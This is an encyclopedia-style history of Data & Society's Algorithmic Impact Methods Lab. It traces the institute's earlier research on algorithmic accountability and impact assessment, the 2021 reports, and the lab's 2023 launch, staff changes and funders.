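# The Founding and Precursors of Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab)

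## Data & Society's work on AI and accountability before 2021

Data & Society, an independent nonprofit research institute in New York, announced its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) in May 2023. The lab's researchers develop methods for assessing how algorithmic and AI systems affect people, with those people taking part.

By then, Data & Society had spent nine years on related questions. danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher, founded the institute to study the social consequences of technologies built on data and automation. It opened in 2014 with twelve fellows and a borrowed meeting room, and had a team of 50 when it published its report covering June 2018 to December 2019. In the report's opening letter, executive director Janet Haven wrote that technical fixes could not solve the problems of governing the internet if they did not address structural social problems.

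### Impact assessments and audits

An algorithmic system is software that makes or informs decisions about people, together with the organisation and setting where people use it. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented process for identifying what such a system may do to people and who must respond. Organisations usually carry it out before they put the system to use. Data & Society's web page for the lab, *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, explains that this is because people can still reduce the risks at that stage. An algorithmic audit is narrower and tests how a system performs or behaves, often checking for error or bias across groups.

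Suppose an employer wants software to sort job applications. An auditor could run past applications through it and compare how often it wrongly rejects qualified women and qualified men. If the two rates differ, the auditor has found a bias. But the harm to applicants is unfair exclusion from a job, and the error rates are only a measurable sign of that harm. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) later drew this distinction. In an impact assessment, assessors would start from the exclusion. They would ask which applicants the software might shut out, and whether it could do so even with equal error rates for men and women, for instance by marking down anyone with a gap in employment. They would also ask who at the employer or the vendor has to answer for the exclusion, and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

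An audit can supply some of the evidence for an impact assessment, and people often confuse the two. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) repeated a warning about this confusion from two British organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK. They had also pointed out that auditing was better developed than assessment, especially for bias.

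### Intelligence & Autonomy, 2014 to 2018

Data & Society was concerned with accountability from the start. *Primer: Algorithmic Accountability*, a short workshop paper from March 2014, described accountability in terms of checks and balances on power and asked how anyone could apply them to algorithms (Kneese, Rosenblat and boyd, 2014). Tamara Kneese returned to the question as AIMLab's project director, a post that Data & Society (2023) announced nine years later.

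The institute's first AI programme, the Intelligence & Autonomy Initiative, began the same year. Its researchers wanted to move the debate away from utopias and dystopias and towards the history and social setting of particular machines. They asked who is responsible when a driverless car causes an accident, and looked for an answer in how courts and companies had dealt with aircraft autopilots and cruise control. Another study examined whether a platform such as Uber could indirectly allow employment discrimination. Data & Society's *Intelligence and Autonomy* page also lists a two-day forum and a booklet. At the forum, in March 2015, experts from different sectors worked through scenarios taken from commissioned science fiction. For the booklet, *An AI Pattern Language*, the researchers interviewed people working in the AI industry about the social problems they ran into.

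Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist, led the research. For her doctorate at Columbia University, she had done fieldwork among the military and contractor communities involved in US Air Force drone operations. The initiative had a similar outlook, with Data & Society arguing on its website that rules for AI should be developed from the bottom up, based on an understanding of "real world conditions on the ground".

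The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation and Microsoft Research provided the initial funding. Microsoft Research also employed boyd. Some of the money for an early critical look at the AI industry therefore came from that industry. The institute says it refuses funding that would compromise its independence, and its published lists of supporters for 2018 and 2019 do not include Microsoft.

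A later grant came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation and the investors Reid Hoffman and Jim Pallotta set up in January 2017. Data & Society put the fund's initial sum at $27 million, while a Knight Foundation evaluation (2022) put it at $26 million. Data & Society was one of nine organisations to receive support in July 2017. It promised ethnographic studies of "intelligent" systems that depend on human labour, and an explanation of why that labour so often goes unseen.

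### The 2018 primer

In the spring of 2017, a group of researchers and fellows from across Data & Society met to discuss accountability. Each wrote a two-page case study from their own field, and the fields included health, education, labour and child protection. Emanuel Moss, who later co-authored the 2021 research, was in the group. Their discussions informed a briefing for the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning members of the US Congress, which the institute published on 18 April 2018 as *Algorithmic Accountability* (Caplan, Donovan and colleagues, 2018). The paper defined algorithmic accountability as assigning responsibility for harm when algorithmic decisions lead to discriminatory and inequitable outcomes.

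Caplan and colleagues' main example was COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, could show that it predicted reoffending about equally well for black and white defendants. In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that it more often wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk and more often wrongly labelled white defendants low-risk. Both findings can be true. Caplan and colleagues concluded that nobody had the standing to settle the dispute. There was no public definition of fairness, so Northpointe could choose its own, and neither the company nor the courts using the program had to answer to anyone when it was challenged.

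They traced the difficulty to several sources, including opacity. Following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, they distinguished deliberate secrecy (usually to protect a trade secret) from an auditor's lack of training and from the complexity of the system itself. Opening the code would address only the first. Independent auditors had tested for discrimination in finance since the 1970s, but they had no agreed standards for assessing an algorithm's social impact, and one prominent set of principles, from the Association for Computing Machinery, left industry with the main responsibility for adopting them. Finally, no agency set standards, carried out audits or enforced anything.

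The primer also drew on Elish's programme. She and her colleague Tim Hwang had written about people who take the legal blame for the errors of a machine they don't fully control, as can happen to airline pilots. Caplan and colleagues called this position a "moral crumple zone" and warned that responsibility tends to fall on people in it when nobody has assigned it in advance.

They called for enforceable policies as a remedy, with audits before and after a product reaches the market and "standardized assessments for any potential harms". They did not specify what such an assessment should contain or who should conduct it.

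### AI on the Ground

Data & Society gives 2018 as the last year of Intelligence & Autonomy. It has not published as clear a start date for its next AI programme, the AI on the Ground Initiative, but its report covering June 2018 to December 2019 lists the initiative as one of four research tracks, with Elish as director. The institute's profile *Madeleine Clare Elish* credits her with having "co-founded and led" the programme and names no other founder.

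AI on the Ground appears to have continued the work of Intelligence & Autonomy in practice, but no announcement confirms a merger or formal replacement. The two programmes shared a leader, a method and the phrase "on the ground", and the Intelligence & Autonomy page directs visitors to AI on the Ground for the institute's "newest AI-related research".

The researchers worked ethnographically, going to the places where people used AI, watching them work and talking to them. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Dr Madeleine Clare Elish* summed up the questions as who benefits, who is harmed and who is accountable once a system leaves the laboratory. *AI in Context*, one of the first studies, looked at family-owned farms and grocery stores that were bringing in "smart" technology. It found that workers had to do extra and sometimes counterintuitive work to fit the new tools to the way the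 business already ran, and it called the people and effort involved "human infrastructures". This was close to what the institute had promised the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund in 2017. A qualitative study of two kinds of business cannot establish how common such hidden work is, but it does give a reason to doubt any evaluation that looks at the software alone, because the workers' extra work would not appear in it.

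Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins then studied AI in clinical care for *Repairing Innovation* (2020). The fieldwork directly informed the institute's thinking about assessment. When Watkins and colleagues listed the ways algorithmic harms are hard to foresee, they cited Elish and Watkins for harms that arise when a system encounters social or technical conditions nobody had anticipated.

Luminate, a philanthropic organisation that the Omidyar Group founded, supported the initiative, and its money also paid for the 2021 report.

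### The first proposals for impact assessments

The idea of an impact assessment for algorithms came partly from within Data & Society and partly from environmental law. Andrew Selbst, a lawyer, was a postdoctoral scholar at the institute when he wrote an article about predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. The article is in the *Georgia Law Review*'s 2017 volume, but the journal didn't post it until February 2018.

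In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, Selbst (2018) argued that police departments were buying tools whose effects they did not understand and had little incentive to investigate. Santa Cruz had reported an 11% fall in burglaries in its first year with one product, but two rigorous academic evaluations, in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, had found no benefit over ordinary policing. The discriminatory effects were even less clear. Because neither constitutional nor anti-discrimination law would force anyone to find out, Selbst proposed requiring police to write an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting such a tool.

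Selbst took the model from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of their planned actions. He thought five of the six requirements in the regulation on environmental impact statements could carry over directly. A department would have to compare all reasonable alternatives, explain the design choices in each, measure how well each one worked using the best available audit methods, and evaluate each one's effect on different racial groups. One of the alternatives had to be doing nothing. Selbst thought this especially important because it would make the department ask whether the tool was better or worse than existing practice. He wanted that question answered before any money was committed, because he warned that afterwards people ask only how a project should go ahead, and no longer whether it should. The public could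 comment, and the threat of a lawsuit would discourage departments from writing a skimpy statement.

Critics had long called the environmental process slow, expensive and toothless. Selbst replied that most of these complaints concerned the details of the environmental statute, but he conceded that a procedural rule would not restrain a department determined to discriminate. He defended the rule as a first step and a way to produce knowledge that would not otherwise exist.

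In April 2018, the same month as the primer, the AI Now Institute, another New York research group with a grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, published a framework for public agencies of every kind. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, presented it as a complement to domain-specific proposals such as Selbst's. Before acquiring a system, an agency would:

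- publish its definition of an "automated decision system";
- disclose the purpose, reach and timetable of the system it had in mind;
- assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to communities, and plan how to deal with them;
- propose a way for outside researchers to examine the system once it was running.

The public could then comment, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use that the agency had failed to correct. Reisman and colleagues wanted the rule to cover every system, however an agency acquired it. They had in mind cases like New Orleans, where the data company Palantir had given the police its analytics platform for free, which made it less visible to the city council. They also contrasted their scheme with the data protection assessments that European law requires, which organisations do not have to publish and which give outside researchers no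 built-in role.

Both proposals give the public more say than a technical audit would, but in both, officials write the assessment and other people respond to it. Reisman and colleagues did ask agencies to talk to affected communities while planning how to deal with harms.

Canada was the first of these cases in which the government required assessment. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers federal systems that departments developed or procured after 1 April 2020. Officials complete the assessment through an online questionnaire, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on the Canadian government wiki GCWiki. The result determines which further requirements apply to the system. Watkins and colleagues called it a "checklist-style" assessment, and it differs greatly from Selbst's comparison of alternatives.

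Another weakness was that departments had to release the results of the assessment, but not necessarily before putting a system into production. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier wording applied that deadline only to completing the assessment. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended closing this gap, and the current directive requires departments to release the results before production.

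In 2019, members of Congress introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies with many users to assess some of their own systems. One sponsor was Yvette Clarke, whose former technology adviser, Mutale Nkonde, had led the 2018 congressional briefing as a Data & Society fellow. Data & Society's account of its policy work lists the briefing and the bill one after the other, but neither this nor Nkonde's connection to Clarke establishes that the briefing led to the bill. Selbst and the legal scholar Margot Kaminski wrote about the bill's shortcomings in *The New York Times*.

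Selbst also helped to launch Data & Society's research project on impact assessments, according to the project's 2021 report. He left for a university post before the project was finished, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Andrew Selbst* profile lists him next at UCLA School of Law. Elish also left, and was at Google by May 2021. She had done most of her work on that year's paper with Watkins while she was still a programme director at the institute.

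Jacob Metcalf, already a researcher on the team, succeeded her at AI on the Ground. According to his Stanford HAI profile, he worked on a project funded by the National Science Foundation that studied how ethics practices emerge in places with no tradition of research ethics, such as technology companies. He also ran a consulting firm that advised clients on ethics. The date of the handover is uncertain, but Metcalf was leading the initiative by May 2023, when he spoke to the news site Semafor about the new lab.

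## The 2021 research on algorithmic impact assessment

In the first half of 2021, Metcalf, Moss, Watkins, Elish and their colleague Ranjit Singh published three pieces from the project that Selbst had helped to start. In March they presented a theoretical paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* followed in May with six observations about how such assessments work. *Assembling Accountability*, a 60-page report published in June, offered regulators and campaigners a framework for judging any proposed AIA.

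Luminate and the National Science Foundation (through PERVADE, a data ethics project) helped pay for the report. Both also helped pay for the two papers, as did the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which supports anthropology.

### Impacts, harms and who answers for them

The researchers used "impact" to mean a measurable stand-in for a harm, like the error rates in the hiring example. People experience a harm differently, so an institution deciding whether a project can go ahead needs a more uniform measure, such as the level of a pollutant in a river. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues found such stand-ins in every field they studied.

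In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, commissioned a fiscal impact assessment of a large development. The consultants expressed the development's effects on schools, policing and fire services as gains or losses to the city's budget. This let the council compare effects that otherwise have no common measure. But a child in an overcrowded classroom would appear in the assessment only as a cost to the city.

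The researchers took their definition of accountability from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable when it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. When an energy company wants to drill for gas on public land, the company is the actor and the agency that grants the permit is the forum. A technology company that audits its own product and publishes the results isn't accountable by this definition, even if the audit is honest. The company has explained itself, but nobody outside it can make it change anything.

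The central claim of the FAccT paper is that impacts and accountability are "co-constructed", meaning that what counts as an impact depends on who has to answer for it, and vice versa. With the hiring software, if the law makes an employer answer for discrimination between men and women, assessors will measure error rates by sex. If nobody has to answer for the rejection of applicants with a gap in employment, assessors have little reason to measure how often it happens, and those applicants then have little evidence to bring before a forum.

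Metcalf and colleagues saw this happening in their own field. Researchers on algorithmic fairness in the United States had concentrated on the groups protected by Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. They thought this was partly because companies wanted to limit their liability and agencies wanted to show compliance.

A gap between impacts and harms therefore weakens accountability as well as accuracy. An organisation answers only for the impacts that its assessment could foresee. If those differ greatly from the harms, it can satisfy the forum while people are still being hurt, and the forum has no grounds for demanding a change. Metcalf and colleagues gave the example of lead, for which officials relied on risk assessments to set permissible levels of exposure. Some of those levels turned out to damage children's thinking and behaviour, even though a company that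 kept within them had complied with the rules.

Judging whether an assessment has caught enough of the harms requires knowing what the harms are, which is what the assessment is supposed to find out. The FAccT paper calls this circle the "assessor's regress". It argues that no measurement can break the circle, which ends only when a legitimate forum, drawing on technical experts, social scientists and affected communities, agrees that the assessment has covered enough. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a forum can agree too early, even with expert support like that presumably behind the old lead limits.

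### Ten components from five fields

For evidence, the researchers turned to five established kinds of assessment:

- fiscal, for the effect of a development on a city's budget;
- environmental;
- human rights, usually for a company's operations;
- data protection, which European law requires when the use of personal data carries high risks;
- privacy, which US federal agencies carry out on their own handling of personal information.

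The researchers read laws, regulations, histories and completed assessments for five kinds of impact assessment, looking for features that all five shared. They chose these five because they addressed concerns similar to those about algorithms, and because institutions that would be involved in algorithmic impact assessments already used them. They left out others, including health and racial equity assessments. Because the researchers did not carry out any assessments themselves, their study can describe how assessments differ but cannot establish which design prevents the most harm.

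They arrived at ten components. The table defines each one and shows how it applies to environmental assessment in the United States and to human rights assessment.

| Component | What it settles | Environmental | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | The law or accepted norm behind the assessment | National Environmental Policy Act | Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which does not oblige companies to carry out assessments |
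| Actor and forum | Who must explain, and who can judge and demand changes | Developer; permitting agency | The company is both |
| Catalysing event | What triggers the assessment | Federal funding or land, or a project that crosses state lines | The company's own decision, often after bad publicity |
| Time frame | Whether it comes before or after the project starts | Before, often with later monitoring | After |
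| Public access | Who can read the assessment | Anyone | Whoever the company allows |
| Public consultation | How the public can contribute | Compulsory, with a period for comments | Optional, usually through interviews |
| Method | How assessors foresee and measure effects | Studies from many sciences, comparing the project with alternatives | Documents and interviews |
| Assessors | Who does the work | Usually a consulting firm | Usually a consulting firm |
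| Impacts | What assessors measure in place of harms | Changes to water, soil, wildlife and other resources | Changes to rights such as security and privacy |
| Harms and redress | The damage people suffer, and how they get a remedy | Mitigation, and the courts | Whatever the company volunteers |

Data & Society illustrated the two columns with real cases. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to build dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming and hired Big Horn Environmental Consultants to assess the plan. In 2018 Facebook hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess its role in the violence in Myanmar. In both cases the company chose its own assessor, so the assessor's independence cannot explain much of the difference between them.

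The forum, the body that receives the findings, explains more of the difference between the two assessments. Big Horn had to compare Anadarko's plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. Its findings went to the Bureau of Land Management, which could refuse the permit, and anyone could comment. BSR visited Myanmar, interviewed about 60 people there and reported to Facebook, which decided what to do next.

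BSR described what had happened as effects on abstract rights. Its report never used the word "refugee", although more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. Metcalf and colleagues counted two mentions of genocide, both in connection with something helpful that Facebook had done or could do. The exercise did have some value. Facebook published the report and, partly because of it, removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including the commander-in-chief's, but no outside body could have required it to do either.

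Environmental assessment is far from an ideal model. The Bureau gave Anadarko its permit. The researchers also cited studies of assessments that overlooked the communities closest to dangerous sites and didn't properly consider other locations, which made land near minority neighbourhoods look like the only workable choice. Objectors can at least sue, and in 2020 opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline won a court ruling that its assessment was inadequate.

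The existing schemes for algorithms had large gaps when measured against the ten components, mostly around the forum. Canada's Department of National Defence decided it did not need to complete an AIA for software it used in a diversity hiring drive, because the software did not make the "final" decision on a candidate. The 2019 bill in Congress would have let companies decide whether to publish their assessments. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from April 2021, relied heavily on developers to vouch for their own compliance and gave the public few chances to object.

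### What a technical audit misses

An algorithmic system that works exactly as its designers specified can do just as much harm as one that fails. Data & Society called this the "specification dilemma" and explained it using facial recognition. False matches have led police to arrest innocent people, and errors have locked transgender drivers out of their Uber accounts. An auditor can find problems like these by comparing error rates across groups. But facial recognition can also do harm when it works as its makers intended. People may stay away from a protest because they know that cameras can identify them, and a stalker can use a face-search app to identify a victim in public.

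Audits do get errors fixed. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis products were least accurate on darker-skinned women. A follow-up study found significantly less bias in the products named in the first audit than in comparable products it had not named. But better accuracy does not help the protester, and arguably makes things worse, since a system that recognises everyone equally well is a better surveillance tool.

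Adding more kinds of expert does not automatically solve the problem either, as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows. In 2015 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, asked for software to help its call-takers decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate. The tool gives them a risk score based on the family's records with the police, schools, mental health services and other agencies, sometimes going back generations. It predicts whether someone will report the child again if the county does not investigate, and whether the child will go into foster care if it does.

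Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the tool's predictions were equally accurate across demographic groups. Two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, considered whether the tool was likely to produce better outcomes than the alternatives, including having no tool. They assumed that families would mostly experience an investigation as support.

Some of the families Virginia Eubanks talked to for her book *Automating Inequality* avoided asking the county for help because every contact created a record that could raise their score. She also objected that the tool predicts how callers, screeners and judges will respond to a child, not whether anyone is hurting the child. If those people have treated some families unfairly, an accurate forecast will repeat the unfairness.

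The researchers remarked that someone who read the accounts one after another might reasonably think they described different systems. They did not blame the county or the designers, whose process they called exemplary. They attributed the differences to the lack of a common unit for comparing equal accuracy with a parent's reluctance to ask for help, and concluded that only a forum with real authority can decide how much weight each should have.

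That seems right where the dispute is about values, but some of the dispute is about facts. Dare and Gambrill's assumption about how families experience investigations is testable, and Eubanks's interviews cannot establish how many families avoid services. Even a powerful forum would need someone to collect that evidence using a sound method.

### From diagnosis to methods

According to Data & Society, no single model of AIA would be effective, because the governing bodies, systems and affected communities vary too much. Watkins and colleagues pointed out that the harms hardest to predict may appear only once people are using the system, so an assessment done before deployment would miss them. Developers also keep changing their software, so an assessment can quickly go out of date.

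*Assembling Accountability* therefore named methods for organising robust assessments as the most pressing need in the field, rather than recommending a standard procedure. These methods include measurement, but also ways to decide who takes part and how to combine what they know.

Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021) put the danger more bluntly in *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, an essay published on 29 June. They accepted that companies would inevitably do some of the assessing themselves, especially before a product's release, when they may have legitimate trade secrets to protect. The worst outcome, they wrote, would be for companies to "get to choose the metrics". A company that chose its own metrics could report its results truthfully and still leave out the harms that mattered. The researchers wanted lawmakers to require assessments and to support ways of measuring that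 industry did not wholly control. AIMLab's launch statement later included a similar warning about Big Tech setting the terms.

*Assembling Accountability* is clear that algorithmic impact assessments should give communities more power, but much less clear about how they could. It recommends bringing affected people into the assessment, paying them for their expertise and experimenting with ways to shift power towards them. It also describes how consultation goes wrong when organisers use people's time without paying for it, hold a hearing only because they have to, or never reach the people most at risk. But it doesn't say who would choose a community's representatives, or what would happen if they objected and the developer wanted to go ahead. It also leaves open whether a government agency should be able to order changes to a private company's system.

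The researchers left these questions open on purpose. They thought an assessment's ability to deal with harm depends partly on communities directing how it develops, which a ready-made design would prevent. This position is reasonable but somewhat circular, since communities would need power to shape the process that is supposed to give them power. In the environmental case, Congress addressed this problem by passing a law, which led to compulsory consultation and gave people grounds to sue. A research institute can't pass laws, but it can develop and test methods before a law exists.

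Watkins and colleagues had been more sceptical in May. They warned that public participation is not the same as accountability to the public. Badly organised participation can become a show of concern, draw vulnerable people into a harmful process or reveal their weaknesses to someone who will exploit them. Assessors may also identify a severe harm to a few people and then excuse it by pointing to small benefits for many. There was little evidence that AIAs would work, or even that they were desirable. Such evidence was slow to emerge, and Data & Society (2024) noted that there were still few public examples of completed assessments.

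AI on the Ground next held a workshop to widen the range of harms that assessors look for. Data & Society's October 2021 call for papers, *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms*, listed the FAccT paper and the June report among the works behind the theme. Moss and Metcalf led the workshop online on 10 and 11 March 2022, and participants discussed fifteen papers in progress. The National Science Foundation award that supported the report also paid for part of the workshop. Data & Society explained that the organisers wanted to start with harms that spread beyond the software, in areas such as medicine, child protection and the natural environment, rather than with privacy and unfairness, which developers can most easily address with technical solutions. The workshop also covered new methods for assessing these wider harms.

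In the same month, Metcalf published an essay, *Raising Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. According to a summary by the CUNY Graduate Center, it calls for the urgent development of methods, centred on the public interest, for systems that dominate much of social life without democratic control.

Elsewhere, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy meant to help reduce algorithmic harms, quoted Moss and Metcalf on how harms travel through social systems such as court decisions. In February 2023 Data & Society began publishing essays from the workshop. In *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms*, Metcalf, Moss and Singh (2023) complained that discussion of AI governance centered on surveillance, bias and opacity, and that this narrow vocabulary left people few ways to intervene. AIMLab launched three months later. *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, another paper connected with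 this research, appeared in June 2023, during the lab's early work, so it was not a published precursor.

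## The launch of AIMLab: mission, staff and funders

When Data & Society (2023) announced AIMLab on 10 May, it said that algorithmic systems had enormous consequences, "yet there is no way to measure their impact", so nobody could hold their builders accountable for harm. The lab's researchers would work with outside partners to show that measurement was possible and could serve the public interest.

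The statement was too strong if taken literally, because auditors had been comparing error rates for years and Canada already required AIAs for federal systems. Metcalf made a narrower claim in the same announcement, that people needed reliable ways to measure consequences "beyond their technical boundaries". In the hiring example, error rates would not show whether rejected applicants fall into debt or stop applying for that kind of work, which an assessor can learn only from the applicants.

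The lab gave priority to affected communities partly for this reason and partly out of fairness. Metcalf said the people most at risk were often already subject to exclusion, coercion and surveillance, and had held the least power to shape the systems. Haven said progress "simply won't be possible" without their perspectives.

Data & Society said the lab would develop methods, pilot them and spread their use, but that its main purpose was not to publish assessments. The institute also acknowledged that an assessment does not by itself prevent harm, cover every possible outcome or make a system more democratically accountable. An assessment can openly document the possible consequences and give people a starting point for debate. AIMLab was not a forum as the 2021 research used the term, and it had no means of creating one.

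Metcalf said that the lab would work to "rebalance power dynamics" between technology companies and the people who use or are affected by their systems. A method could do this only indirectly. Lawmakers might require companies to use it, or a community group might use it to show what a company's own assessment had left out. The announcement did not explain how either would happen or who would speak for a community, a question the 2021 report had left open. It also gave no timetable, budget or first case.

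Data & Society invited partners, including community groups, regulators, academics and technology firms. Developers usually control access to a system until it goes into use, which may explain why firms were included despite the warning that Big Tech must not set the terms. But a lab that relies on a company for access also has to worry about losing it. Data & Society asked only for "mutually aligned interests or research practices", and did not say how it would handle a disagreement.

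A later version of the lab's web page described a "dual commitment to experiment and to standardize". Data & Society had concluded in 2021 that no single model of assessment would work everywhere, so it is not obvious what the lab could standardise. Most plausibly, it could standardise procedures, such as how to find and pay participants, and decide which impacts to assess case by case.

### Why the lab opened in 2023

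Metcalf explained the timing to Semafor, which was first to report the story. Several state and federal bills would have required companies to assess their systems before deploying them, but he said no one knew how to do these assessments. If the bills passed before anyone had tested methods that took affected people into account, he said, "the tech companies will get to grade their own homework". He expected the lab to focus on high-stakes uses such as hiring, public benefits and criminal justice.

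One of these bills was the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a new version of the 2019 bill. It would have required companies to assess automated systems used for "critical decisions", including their bias and effectiveness. According to the AI Now Institute, the House version put the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, in charge of implementing the assessments. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, four months before AIMLab's launch, so Metcalf was preparing for laws that might come later.

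His argument about the order of events is convincing. Once a law requires assessments, companies have to use some method, and the first one they settle on may be hard to replace. But even with a better method, companies could still assess themselves. A company could apply AIMLab's approach to its own product, choose whom to consult and keep the results private. As with Anadarko and Facebook, much would depend on who received the findings.

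The policy setting also included a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Department of Commerce. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), published on 13 April, sought views on how to give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. NTIA planned to use the replies in a report on accountability policy.

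In its launch announcement, Data & Society cited NTIA's consultation as a sign that the public needed independent ways to check AI systems. NTIA had asked about both regulation and self-regulation, so the emphasis on independence came at least partly from Data & Society.

The institute's reply to NTIA addressed power more directly than the launch announcement had. In *Response to the NTIA’s Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Oduro, Singh and Metcalf (2023) called for mandatory impact assessments, public documentation and means of redress. They argued that people could not protect themselves without a legal right to inspect algorithmic systems and demand changes. On this view, AIMLab could supply the methods, but only legislation could make companies act on the findings.

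Later in the year, after President Biden's executive order on AI, the White House Office of Management and Budget drafted guidance for federal agencies that included impact assessments. Data & Society's *Annual Report 2023* claimed that the guidance built on the 2021 report and on AIMLab's work. The 2021 report may well have had some influence. The claim is harder to believe for AIMLab, which was less than six months old, and the only evidence the institute offered for it was that the guidance recommended the same tool.

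The annual report also described "considerable buzz" around the launch and cited coverage in Semafor and Politico. Politico's article, "Algorithms Get a New Watchdog", appeared in its Digital Future Daily newsletter on 12 July 2023. The headline didn't quite fit, because AIMLab's main purpose was to work out how to assess algorithms, rather than to monitor particular companies or products and report on them as a watchdog does.

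### The first team

Metcalf, the director of AI on the Ground, spoke for the lab at its launch. On the day the Politico article appeared, Data & Society (2023) announced that Tamara Kneese had joined as AIMLab's senior researcher and first project director, responsible for its strategy and coordination. Her colleagues on the project were Metcalf, Ranjit Singh and Meg Young, and the institute expected to add a technical researcher soon.

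Metcalf brought the theory from the 2021 research, which Singh had also worked on, and his own earlier work on how ethics practices develop inside technology companies. Singh holds a doctorate in science and technology studies from Cornell University, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ranjit Singh*, and wrote his dissertation on the use of biometric data to run welfare services in India. He was interested in why the same data system works for some people and fails for others, a difference that an average error rate can hide. As AIMLab's qualitative researcher, he used interviews and multi-sited ethnography, following a system through the places where people encounter it. He also had a role in guiding the ethics of Data & Society's research.

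Kneese had a doctorate in media, culture and communication from New York University and had been a research assistant at Data & Society while earning it. She had studied platform labour and taught at the University of San Francisco. She had also worked on Intel's green software team before becoming lead researcher at the Green Software Foundation, and she volunteered with the Tech Workers Coalition. Her experience gave the lab a way to study algorithms' effects on the environment and on workers, which accuracy tests leave out.

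Young was the participatory methods researcher. She uses participatory action research, in which the people affected help set the questions and use the results. After a doctorate at the University of Washington, she had been a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell Tech and a fellow in New York City's Office of Technology Innovation, according to Data & Society's *Meg Young*. Much of her research is about digital rights in city government. Of the team's specialisms, hers was the closest to the question of how to give communities more power, which the 2021 report had left unanswered.

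The technical post probably went to Briana Vecchione, although no announcement confirms it. She was on the institute's staff in 2023, and Data & Society (2024) called her an "AIMLab Researcher" in its review of 2024. Data & Society's *Briana Vecchione* gives her current title as technical researcher with AI on the Ground. She has a doctorate in information science from Cornell and works on measurement, evaluation design and audit tools.

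In 2024 she, Metcalf and three co-authors won a best paper award at FAccT for a study of New York City's Local Law 144. The law was the first to require fairness audits of commercial algorithmic systems, in this case hiring tools, so the researchers could study what happens when such audits become a legal duty.

Only one of the team's five posts was technical, which reflected the institute's view that many harms arise outside the software. The lab was better equipped to find out how people experienced a system than to test one at scale.

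### Staff changes, 2024 to 2026

Kneese led AIMLab for about a year and a half. By December 2024, Data & Society was already describing her as director of a new programme on climate, technology and justice. The institute formally launched the programme on 30 January 2025 and named Young as her successor at AIMLab, according to *Data and Society project announcement* (2025), a repost of the institute's text by ADM+S, an Australian research centre. Data & Society called Young's work on participation since 2023 "key" to the lab's early successes.

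Kneese took some of AIMLab's approach into a planning project she led, funded by the National Science Foundation, on assessing AI's environmental effects with the communities most affected, including those near data centres. Data & Society's *Tamara Kneese* describes the project as building on the lab's participatory frameworks. She has since left the staff but remains an affiliate. She became a senior research scientist at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups. In 2026 the University of Virginia's Environmental Institute announced that she would join it for a year from September.

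Singh now directs AI on the Ground, according to Data & Society's *Ranjit Singh*. Metcalf still held the post in December 2024, and the date of the change is unclear.

Data & Society's *Annual Report* for 2025 records that Young led AIMLab through that year, when it published a toolkit for conducting assessments. On 12 May 2026 Data & Society launched AI Civics, a two-year public education programme led by Young that aims to give people more say over how AI enters their workplaces, schools and public services (Data & Society 2026). The programme began with libraries, in partnership with the Digital Public Library of America, and its staff planned to approach unions, faith groups and educators next. Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropies, provided $2 million.

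The institute has not described AI Civics as AIMLab's successor, although the two share a leader and a commitment to public participation. When it announced AI Civics, the institute traced it to a series of public events at the New York Public Library in autumn 2025 and did not mention AIMLab. AI Civics teaches people how to influence decisions about AI in general, while AIMLab developed ways to assess particular systems.

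Data & Society's profile of Young says that she "previously served" as AIMLab's project director, and it is unclear who, if anyone, has replaced her. In July 2026 the lab's web page named no director, but it still offered the toolkit and described the lab's work in the present tense. The institute's pages gave no sign that the lab had formally closed. The present tense is weak evidence of new research, however, and the lab may now mainly host completed work.

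### Funders

At the launch, Data & Society named two funders, each supporting the lab "in part": the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network founded by George Soros, and the Siegel Family Endowment, set up by the investor David Siegel. The Siegel Family Endowment gave its support through its fellows programme. The announcement did not say how much either gave or where the rest of the money came from.

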